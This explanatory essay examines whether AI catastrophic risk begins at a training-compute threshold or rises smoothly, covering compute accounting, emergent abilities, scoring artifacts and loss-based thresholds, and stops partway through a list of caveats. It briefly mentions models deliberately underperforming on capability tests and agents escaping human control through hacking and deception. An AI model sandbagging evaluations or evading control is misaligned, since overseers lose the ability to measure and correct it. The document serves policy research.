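# Does AI risk begin at a threshold of training compute, or rise continuously with scale?

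## What would it mean for danger to begin at a certain amount of compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. For more than a decade, developers have built more capable models largely by using more of it. That growth worries people who study catastrophic risk, because a capable enough model might help someone attack critical networks or make a biological weapon, or might escape human control. One proposed remedy is an international ceiling on training compute, above which nobody may train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for international AI agreements, lists proposed ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. The proposals may differ partly because of different readings of the evidence about where danger starts, and partly because of different assumptions about whether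 it starts at any particular amount of compute.

### What training compute counts

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

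A language model's training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 arises because each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^23 that Pistillo and colleagues cite. About 1,700 A100s would take a week to do that much computation at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows tenfold every twenty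 months.

Most of this compute has gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text or code across a very large collection. Its average error is the pretraining loss. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate this loss to compute, model size and quantity of data when the training method stays fixed. They are power laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss, or at least the part that training can remove, by about the same proportion. They work well enough for planning. OpenAI fitted one to small models and predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its much larger 2023 model, with high accuracy.

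Developers then put the model through post-training, which is everything they do after pretraining to bring out or add abilities, such as fine-tuning it on examples or rewarding it for good answers. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the pretraining compute, yet post-training techniques could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They therefore wanted regulators to count only pretraining, whereas the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning too. Since then, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training, has grown in relative importance, as has inference compute, which a finished model uses to work on a task.

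A single inference takes little compute. For GPT-3, Pistillo and colleagues put it at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a trillionth of the training run. But a developer can reach a given level of performance with less training by letting a model reason at length, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

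Although the worry is about harm, a threshold based on compute is useful mainly because compute can be known before training. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million using a low rental rate, has to work out the compute in advance to budget for it. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists, and even then a test can miss an ability, or the developer or the model can underperform on purpose. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data, though according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. The argument from timing is especially strong for a ceiling, because a ban on making something has to refer to a property that people can establish before anyone makes it.

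### The chain from compute to harm

Training compute affects the risk of catastrophe through several steps. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability makes some harms more likely or worse. Heim and Koessler stress that all three correlations are imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. At any of these steps, a gradual change can become a sudden jump, or a jump can be smoothed out.

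The relationship between training compute and loss is about as smooth as any in the field, provided the method stays the same. This is partly because loss averages a model's errors over every sort of text, so a model that suddenly mastered long multiplication would barely change it. Loss can still jump if a developer changes the architecture or training algorithm between runs, because the new run then follows a different curve.

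The link from loss to capability is less smooth. On a benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication, smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, then scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers dispute whether such emergent abilities, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, are real discontinuities or products of all-or-nothing scoring. On some tasks, scores fell for a while as models got larger. Post-training also affects this link. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes AI development as pretraining that creates latent capabilities, followed by techniques that draw them out. If that is right, a new technique could produce a jump in an old model's capabilities without more pretraining, and a series of small techniques could spread a jump over months.

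How much harm a model's capabilities cause depends on conditions outside the model. Heim and Koessler point to the number, ability and willingness of malicious actors, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly objects that compute doesn't account for how widely people distribute and adopt a model. These factors can make danger rise gradually even when a benchmark score jumps. If would-be attackers differ in skill, for example, each improvement in a model brings an attack within reach of a few more of them. But if a single difficult step has stopped every attacker, a modest gain in capability at that step may remove the obstacle for all of them at once. A sharp rise on a capability test is therefore weak evidence of a sharp rise in harm, and a smooth fall in loss is even weaker evidence of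 how harm will change.

### Three shapes for the risk curve

A ceiling limits training compute, so the useful graph relates compute directly to risk and leaves out the steps between them. This graph, the risk curve, plots the yearly probability of catastrophe against the logarithm of the largest training run that the rules allow. Nobody has measured it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can calculate risk from historical data and known ways of failing. Still, the curve has few possible shapes, and the invented figures below show three that run from almost no risk at 10^24 FLOP to 8% a year at 10^28.

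| Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Sharp threshold | Gradual rise | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 10^25 | about 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 10^26 | about 0% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 10^27 | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| 10^28 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

At a sharp threshold, risk goes from negligible to unacceptable as compute grows by no more than about half an order of magnitude, a factor of roughly three. In the table, this happens between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A gradual rise spreads the same increase over several orders of magnitude, with no such jump. In the staircase, risk jumps several times and stays level in between, as might happen if different dangerous capabilities arrived at different scales.

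Published arguments often assume that risk rises gradually, without specifying the curve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that as AI agents grow more capable, they become more likely to escape human control, which takes enough skill at things like hacking and deception, and could do more damage if they did. This supports a rising curve but leaves its steepness open, because agents might become skilled enough to escape within a narrow range of capability.

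The vertical axis also combines two kinds of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of AI development, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which accumulates with each gain in capability. A ceiling that held capability still would end the second danger but not the first. If capability kept growing under the ceiling through better methods, both would continue.

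### When the starting point is a single number

A single threshold for danger, such as 10^26 FLOP, makes sense only if risk rises with compute. Among general-purpose models built in similar ways, it probably does, but it does not necessarily do so across different kinds of model. Specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the structure of proteins, generally take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, but a few of them could still be dangerous. Even for general-purpose models, whether risk rises with compute is less certain for accidents than for misuse. People rely more heavily on a more capable model, which makes its failures more serious, but it may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a different design of AI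 that would generally become safer with more compute.

The risk must also rise within a narrow range of compute. If the rise spans four orders of magnitude, "begins" could refer to the first detectable increase or to the point where the risk becomes intolerable, and the second may take thousands of times more compute than the first.

The claim also requires the training method to stay fixed, but methods vary between developers. Post-training gains can be equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 to 20, or 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, which is more than the half order of magnitude that defines a sharp threshold. Two developers could each train a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP and end up on opposite sides of even a perfectly sharp jump in capability, because one was better at post-training. Methods also improve over time, which shifts the whole curve towards smaller training runs. *The Closing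 Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, states that in practice a training threshold works only while the models people can train below it remain non-dangerous.

Finally, people have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. On a gradual curve, that tolerance alone determines where unacceptable danger begins, so it can't be left as a separate political question to settle after the science. In the table's gradual column, risk rises from zero at 10^24 FLOP by 2 percentage points per order of magnitude. Someone who tolerates a 1% yearly risk will say that unacceptable danger begins at 10^24.5, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who tolerates 3% will say 10^25.5, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Their answers differ by a factor of ten, even though they accept the same curve and evidence.

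In general, if risk rises by *s* percentage points per order of magnitude, two tolerances that differ by *d* points give starting points that differ by a factor of 10^(*d*/*s*), so disagreement about tolerance matters less when the curve is steeper. If risk at the sharp threshold in the table rises evenly by 8 points over half an order of magnitude, *s* is 16, and tolerances of 1% and 3% give starting points that differ by a factor of only about 1.3. On the staircase, a change in tolerance either leaves the starting point where it was or moves it to another step. Tolerances of 1% and 2% both put it at the first step, below 10^25 FLOP, while a tolerance of 4% puts it at the second, somewhere between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

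Real tolerances for risk can differ by a factor of 100. Under the UK nuclear industry's standards, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If AI risk at the low end of the curve grew tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, it would take 100 times as much compute to reach the higher level as the lower one.

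### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The nuclear figures come from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguishes three kinds of threshold that AI policy discussions tend to call by the same name. A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. The tolerances of 1% and 3% above are risk thresholds, with catastrophe as the severity. A capability threshold is a level of ability that makes further safety measures necessary, such as being able to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute.

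Koessler and colleagues recommend different uses for risk, capability and compute thresholds. They argue that risk thresholds are the ideal basis for decisions but depend on estimates that are still highly unreliable. For now, they think risk thresholds should help people choose capability thresholds, which should be the main trigger for action, including a pause. In their view, compute thresholds should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, but should not be used to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

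Defenders of a compute ceiling reply that better measures of danger are unusable for setting a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that capability evaluations cannot cover every danger an advanced system might pose, including unknown ones, and so should help to recalibrate a compute limit over time instead of replacing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less supportive. It describes restricting large runs as an imprecise way to reduce risk that may bring marginal gains when the stakes are high, and says the size of a run is unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy for danger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found a clear lack of consensus in the literature, with some authors in favour of compute thresholds, some against, and others willing to accept them only alongside measures closer to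 risk.

The objection to using compute this way is strongest when someone tries to derive the number. They would have to choose a tolerable level of risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it by tracing how those capabilities could lead to harm, and then estimate how much compute produces them. The last two steps each add error. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude just to allow for future improvements in post-training, and that buffer alone would be twice as wide as a sharp threshold.

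## Do abilities appear suddenly as training grows?

The best-known evidence for sudden jumps comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of cases in which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then scored much better. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers have since used the word in other senses, such as for an ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several of these senses. Sudden appearance with scale is the sense that matters for a compute ceiling, because if dangerous abilities appear this way, a limit just below the jump would keep them out of reach.

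### The first reports of jumps

Most of the cases came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. Others involved a technique, such as having the model write out its reasoning, that didn't help small models or made them perform worse, but began to help at a certain size. Wei and colleagues reported these scales, among others.

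| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, once written steps help | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, once written reasoning helps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 4- to 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
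| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The most striking case was the Word in Context test, which even the largest GPT-3 model failed. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with the same general design and about eight times as much compute, so extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would fail.

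The jumps in the table are spread across more than four orders of magnitude of training compute, so they did not share a threshold, even if every jump was real. The threshold for a single ability also varied between models. On the arithmetic benchmark where GPT-3 left chance level at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, LaMDA, a Google model, did so at about 10^23. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks that larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, possibly because Google trained it on better data. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not permanently fixed.

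The data were also too sparse to show how sudden the jumps were. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did clearly better. Performance could have jumped at one point in that thirtyfold range or risen gradually across it. On Word in Context, the two PaLM models on either side of the jump differed about eightfold in training compute. A sharp threshold has to fit within a factor of about three in compute, and these graphs had too few points to distinguish one from a rise three times as wide.

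### The argument from scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give a point for a perfect answer and nothing for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *m* tokens of an answer right is about *p*^*m*. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 50% to 70% increases the score by 14 points, from 3% to 17%, while raising it from 70% to 90% increases the score by 42 points, to 59%. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they aren't, but the formula's curves looked much like the published ones.

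"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, performance on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

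"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers, and found possible jumps in ability under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods. Among jumps that a researcher had identified by hand, over 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The latter gives full credit whenever the model assigns the right option the highest probability, even by a small margin. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when its answers were rescored by the probability it gave to the right option. The researchers also produced a jump by changing how they scored a small image-compression network. The network reproduced photographs with steadily less error as it grew, but it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they counted only photographs with an error below a cutoff.

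Wei and colleagues had already found in their 2022 paper that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were becoming more likely to give the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They didn't think scoring explained every jump, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the claimed jumps "evaporate" and calls the cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps in BIG-Bench notably strict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by the probability of the correct answer and still found that performance stayed flat before it rose.

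The scoring argument therefore shows that a jump on an all-or-nothing test is poor evidence of a jump inside the model. It does not rule out real jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further in an article on their work, with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Such foresight would require choosing the right smooth measure in advance and knowing what value of it meant danger. People drew most of the smooth curves in this dispute after the jump, when they already knew which ability to look for.

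### When only complete success counts

An all-or-nothing score may misrepresent a model's abilities and still be the right way to measure a danger. Someone who gets 31 steps of a pathogen protocol right but ruins the last may have no pathogen to release. Snell and colleagues say more generally that in many policy-relevant settings, the quantity that matters may itself be all-or-nothing.

An improvement of nine percentage points on each step of a long task can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. One simulated network attack that evaluators use to test models has 32 steps. If the steps are independent and every one must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 3% of the time. The completion rate rises to 19% at 95% per step, and to 72% at 99%.

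Real attackers can succeed more often than this arithmetic implies by starting again after a failure, repeating only the step that failed, or having a skilled person do the parts that the model often gets wrong. The table shows three cases, assuming that attempts are independent and that the person never fails.

| Success at each step | All 32 steps, one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | One retry allowed at each step | A person does 16 of the steps |
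|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 8% | 27% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | 97% | 72% | 19% |
| 95% | 19% | over 99% | 92% | 44% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% | over 99% | 85% |

Attackers can also profit from partial success. An intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have files worth selling, so the danger can begin well before a model's score on the complete task rises. But retrying doesn't always work, because a failed break-in may alert the defenders, a failed experiment may use up scarce material, and a model that lacks the knowledge for one step will fail there every time.

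None of this settles whether the danger rises within a narrow range of compute. Suppose that the loss on each step falls as a power law in compute. This loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of getting the step right, and it is close to the error rate when errors are rare. In the formula from Schaeffer and colleagues, a task with more steps then needs more compute to reach a given success rate, but the rise is no steeper on a logarithmic scale. Whether the task has 5 steps or 32, going from 10% to 90% success requires the loss on each step to fall about 22-fold. If the loss halves whenever compute doubles, that takes 22 times as much compute, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. For the rise to fit within half an order of magnitude, the loss would have to fall nearly 500-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Under this model, all-or-nothing success comes late and looks sudden because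 the early part of the rise is too low to see, but there is a sharp threshold only if the individual steps improve extraordinarily fast.

Retries can make the rise steeper. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success goes from 10% to 90% as per-step success climbs from about 81% to 89%. If loss halves with each doubling of compute, that increase takes only 1.8 times as much compute, which is well within the definition of a sharp threshold. The usual reply, that attackers can retry, is therefore a good reason to expect danger earlier than a single-attempt test suggests, but it is weak support for a gradual rise. Variation among attackers does make the rise more gradual. On the same assumptions, someone with a single attempt needs a model trained with about seven times as much compute to have a 50% chance of success as someone with 100 attempts. Differences in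 skill, patience and outside help would spread the rise further.

### One size of model, two outcomes

Both sides of the original dispute mostly compared one model of each size. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), this hides important variation caused by the random seed, a number that sets a model's initial parameters and often the order of its training data. The researchers trained many copies of small models that differed only in their seeds, and found that some learned a skill while others of the same size did not.

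In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the models could extend the method to longer numbers. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, and so did the average score. But the most common score, which is roughly what a researcher with a single run would see, jumped from low to high. A graph with one model per size could show a jump or a steady climb, depending on the random seeds. A similar experiment on counting also produced two clusters, but the average score fell as size increased over some ranges, apparently because a smaller share of the models succeeded.

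Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes continuously as the model does. The successful and unsuccessful models still formed visibly separate clusters. Each model had either learned the method or not, so the jump was real for an individual model even though the probability of a jump changed smoothly.

Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of two Alibaba Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 80 times for each mix of training data. They then retrained the models on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10% they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score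 for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 reached about the guessing level or better. The larger model did so with only 10%. The split also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU, where a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster (*p* < 0.001), but not in their ordinary training loss. However, the successful group had mainly learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

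In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a wrong shortcut. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the shortcut.

If dangerous abilities behave like this, a ceiling changes the probability that a run will produce one, and the number of runs below the ceiling matters as well as their size. If 10% of runs at the permitted maximum acquire a certain ability, and ten developers each train one model at that size, the chance that at least one model acquires it is 65%, assuming the outcomes are independent. Zhao and colleagues found something like a true threshold in the addition task, where models with fewer than three layers, or with a single attention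 head per layer, never succeeded. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a ceiling based on it would have to be much lower than the visible jump.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training and several random seeds. They tracked simple skills, such as continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then shot up between one saved copy and the next, at different times for different seeds. Larger models made the jump earlier on average and failed less often. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the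 researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared in that copy too.

This is good evidence against the view that scoring creates every jump, because the probability of a token is a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also supports this conclusion, reporting simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including the vocabulary a model uses. But these are small models. The largest that Baherwani and colleagues examined has 410 million parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. They describe the skills as relatively elementary and leave open whether larger models acquire sophisticated abilities in the same way.

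*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claimed jump is more credible if it survives changes to the scoring and the prompt, still appears when researchers separate easy questions from hard ones, and can be traced to a new mechanism inside the model. The simple skills in Pythia do well on the scoring and mechanism checks. No dangerous capability has yet passed all of these checks in the published work discussed here.

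### How small jumps can make a smooth curve

Pretraining loss could fall smoothly even if models acquire each skill suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. It supposes that prediction depends on a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that a model has either learned each one or not. It also supposes that some quanta are useful far more often than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first. Each new quantum would then cause a small, sudden drop in loss, but with enough of them the total would look like a smooth curve.

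The smooth curve is a power law if the usefulness of the skills follows one, meaning that the *k*th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still makes avoidable errors whenever it needs one of the others, and the frequencies of those missing skills add up to a total proportional to *n*^−α. With α = 0.4, skill number 100 comes up about 1/25 as often as skill number 10, and learning ten times as many skills removes about 60% of the avoidable loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, so loss follows a power law in model size too.

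Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that average loss could fall smoothly while individual abilities appeared abruptly. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits of a binary string was odd or even. As the networks and datasets grew, the networks learned individual subtasks fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell along a smooth power law.

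The pattern was less clear in real language. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes instead that models learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The findings on Pythia's attention heads support sudden learning, at least for simple skills. Either way, a smooth loss curve cannot rule out a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. If each dangerous capability had its own threshold, a similar averaging might make the total risk rise smoothly.

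The model also implies that the order in which skills are learned depends on how often the training data require them, not on how difficult or dangerous people consider them, so rarely used skills are learned late. But a developer can make a skill appear earlier by adding data that require it. In the Qwen experiments, for example, training the smaller model on more MMLU questions had much the same effect as switching to the larger one. Even a real jump would therefore happen at different amounts of compute for developers with different data.

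### Predicting a jump from smaller models

A jump in ability would be less of a problem for policy if people could predict it. They sometimes can once the ability has begun to improve. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. But when every existing model still performs at chance level, there is no trend to extrapolate.

Snell and colleagues partly solved the problem of predicting when an ability will appear. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the weaker the model in which it first appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss, since models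 of different sizes with the same loss performed alike.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, fitting the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checking it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It worked on all four benchmarks, but only a short way ahead. On MMLU, it could predict jumps at up to 4.3 times the compute of the models used to make the prediction. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 2.3 on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, that gives between about six months and a year of warning. Snell and colleagues also used Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, to predict that the series would begin to solve problems from a hard programming benchmark at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check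 this because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

Even a warning one doubling of compute ahead could be valuable for setting a ceiling, if regulators knew which ability to test and had the data to fine-tune for it. But fine-tuning a model to attack networks or design pathogens in order to predict when its successors will do so has obvious drawbacks. The method may also work less well for abilities that combine many skills, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the abilities that people fear are of this kind.

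Another approach is to look for early signs of an ability inside a model during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each developed an attention head that looks back at the previous token, which is part of the mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. When this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained that ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with a lead of about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language that rewarded attention to the previous token for other reasons, the head gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had blocked the ability. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. The method works only when the mechanism behind an ability is known, and for most dangerous abilities nobody knows it. The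 warning also comes after training has begun, so a developer could use it to stop a run, but a government could not use it to decide in advance where to set the limit.

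## Does prediction error reveal thresholds that compute hides?

Different models might gain an ability at the same pretraining loss even if they need different amounts of compute to reach that loss. Two developers who each use 10^24 FLOP can end up with different losses because one has better data or a more efficient design. If abilities depend on loss, however a model reached it, a sharp threshold in loss could look blurred on a graph of compute.

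### Models with the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this idea by training more than 30 models from scratch. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, much the same design, and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and trained on 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested the models, along with copies saved partway through the longest runs, on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese.

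When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses matched. On eight benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, the school maths problems of GSM8K, a Chinese set of exam questions, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

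The same threshold would have been hard to see on a graph of compute. One of the models that passed it had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, using about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute at which Wei and colleagues saw GPT-3 beat chance on MMLU.

Du and colleagues also addressed the argument that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. When they measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, MMLU results still stayed flat until loss fell to the same threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but the researchers argue that this improvement was meaningless. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A scores 1.5 and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither knows anything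 about the questions. The models did better than 0.75 only once their loss was below about 2.2.

The shared threshold on four benchmarks is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because two of the benchmarks are Chinese counterparts of the other two. The question format may also partly explain the jump on MMLU. According to *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a model it trained from scratch, the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all typically emerges only at a surprisingly large scale. But format can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K asks for a written answer, and a multiple-choice reading test in the same experiment improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the threshold appeared because the four benchmarks were harder.

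Performance also began to rise at a loss of 2.2 rather than jumping. In the paper's formula, performance is no better than guessing while loss is above the threshold, and it improves as loss falls further below it. The formula doesn't require this improvement to be fast, and Du and colleagues describe it as gradual on these benchmarks. A limit set at such a threshold would prevent the ability entirely, but a slightly looser limit would allow only a little of it.

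The single curve also depended on keeping the data fixed. Michaud and colleagues' theory explains why: models learn skills in order of how often their training data require them. Two models with the same data and the same loss should therefore have learned roughly the same skills, but models trained on different data could reach the same loss with different skills. Du and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compare losses across different text collections or tokenizers. They also cite earlier work in which models with equal losses performed differently after fine-tuning because their architectures differed. Even with the same data, loss may not distinguish between models close to a threshold, as Zhao and colleagues found with their small Qwen models.

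### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI made a bolder version of the claim, about abilities directly relevant to catastrophic risk. Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models (models before post-training) from GPT-3.5 onwards. He matched several of these losses to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

| Loss | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
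|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Later models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Over 45% |
| 0.76 | Unnamed | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected | Further major abilities, not yet known | 50% to 51% |

The last column converts each loss into a probability, *e*^(−loss), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. This probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. By this measure, the model behind the original ChatGPT is only ten percentage points below one that solves research problems in mathematics.

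The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge pretraining progress. He notes that it would be a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. The losses also can't be compared with the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, because the text and tokenizer differ.

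Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, gives four caveats:

- Developers train on different data and test on different text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Writing out a chain of reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but does not lower its loss.
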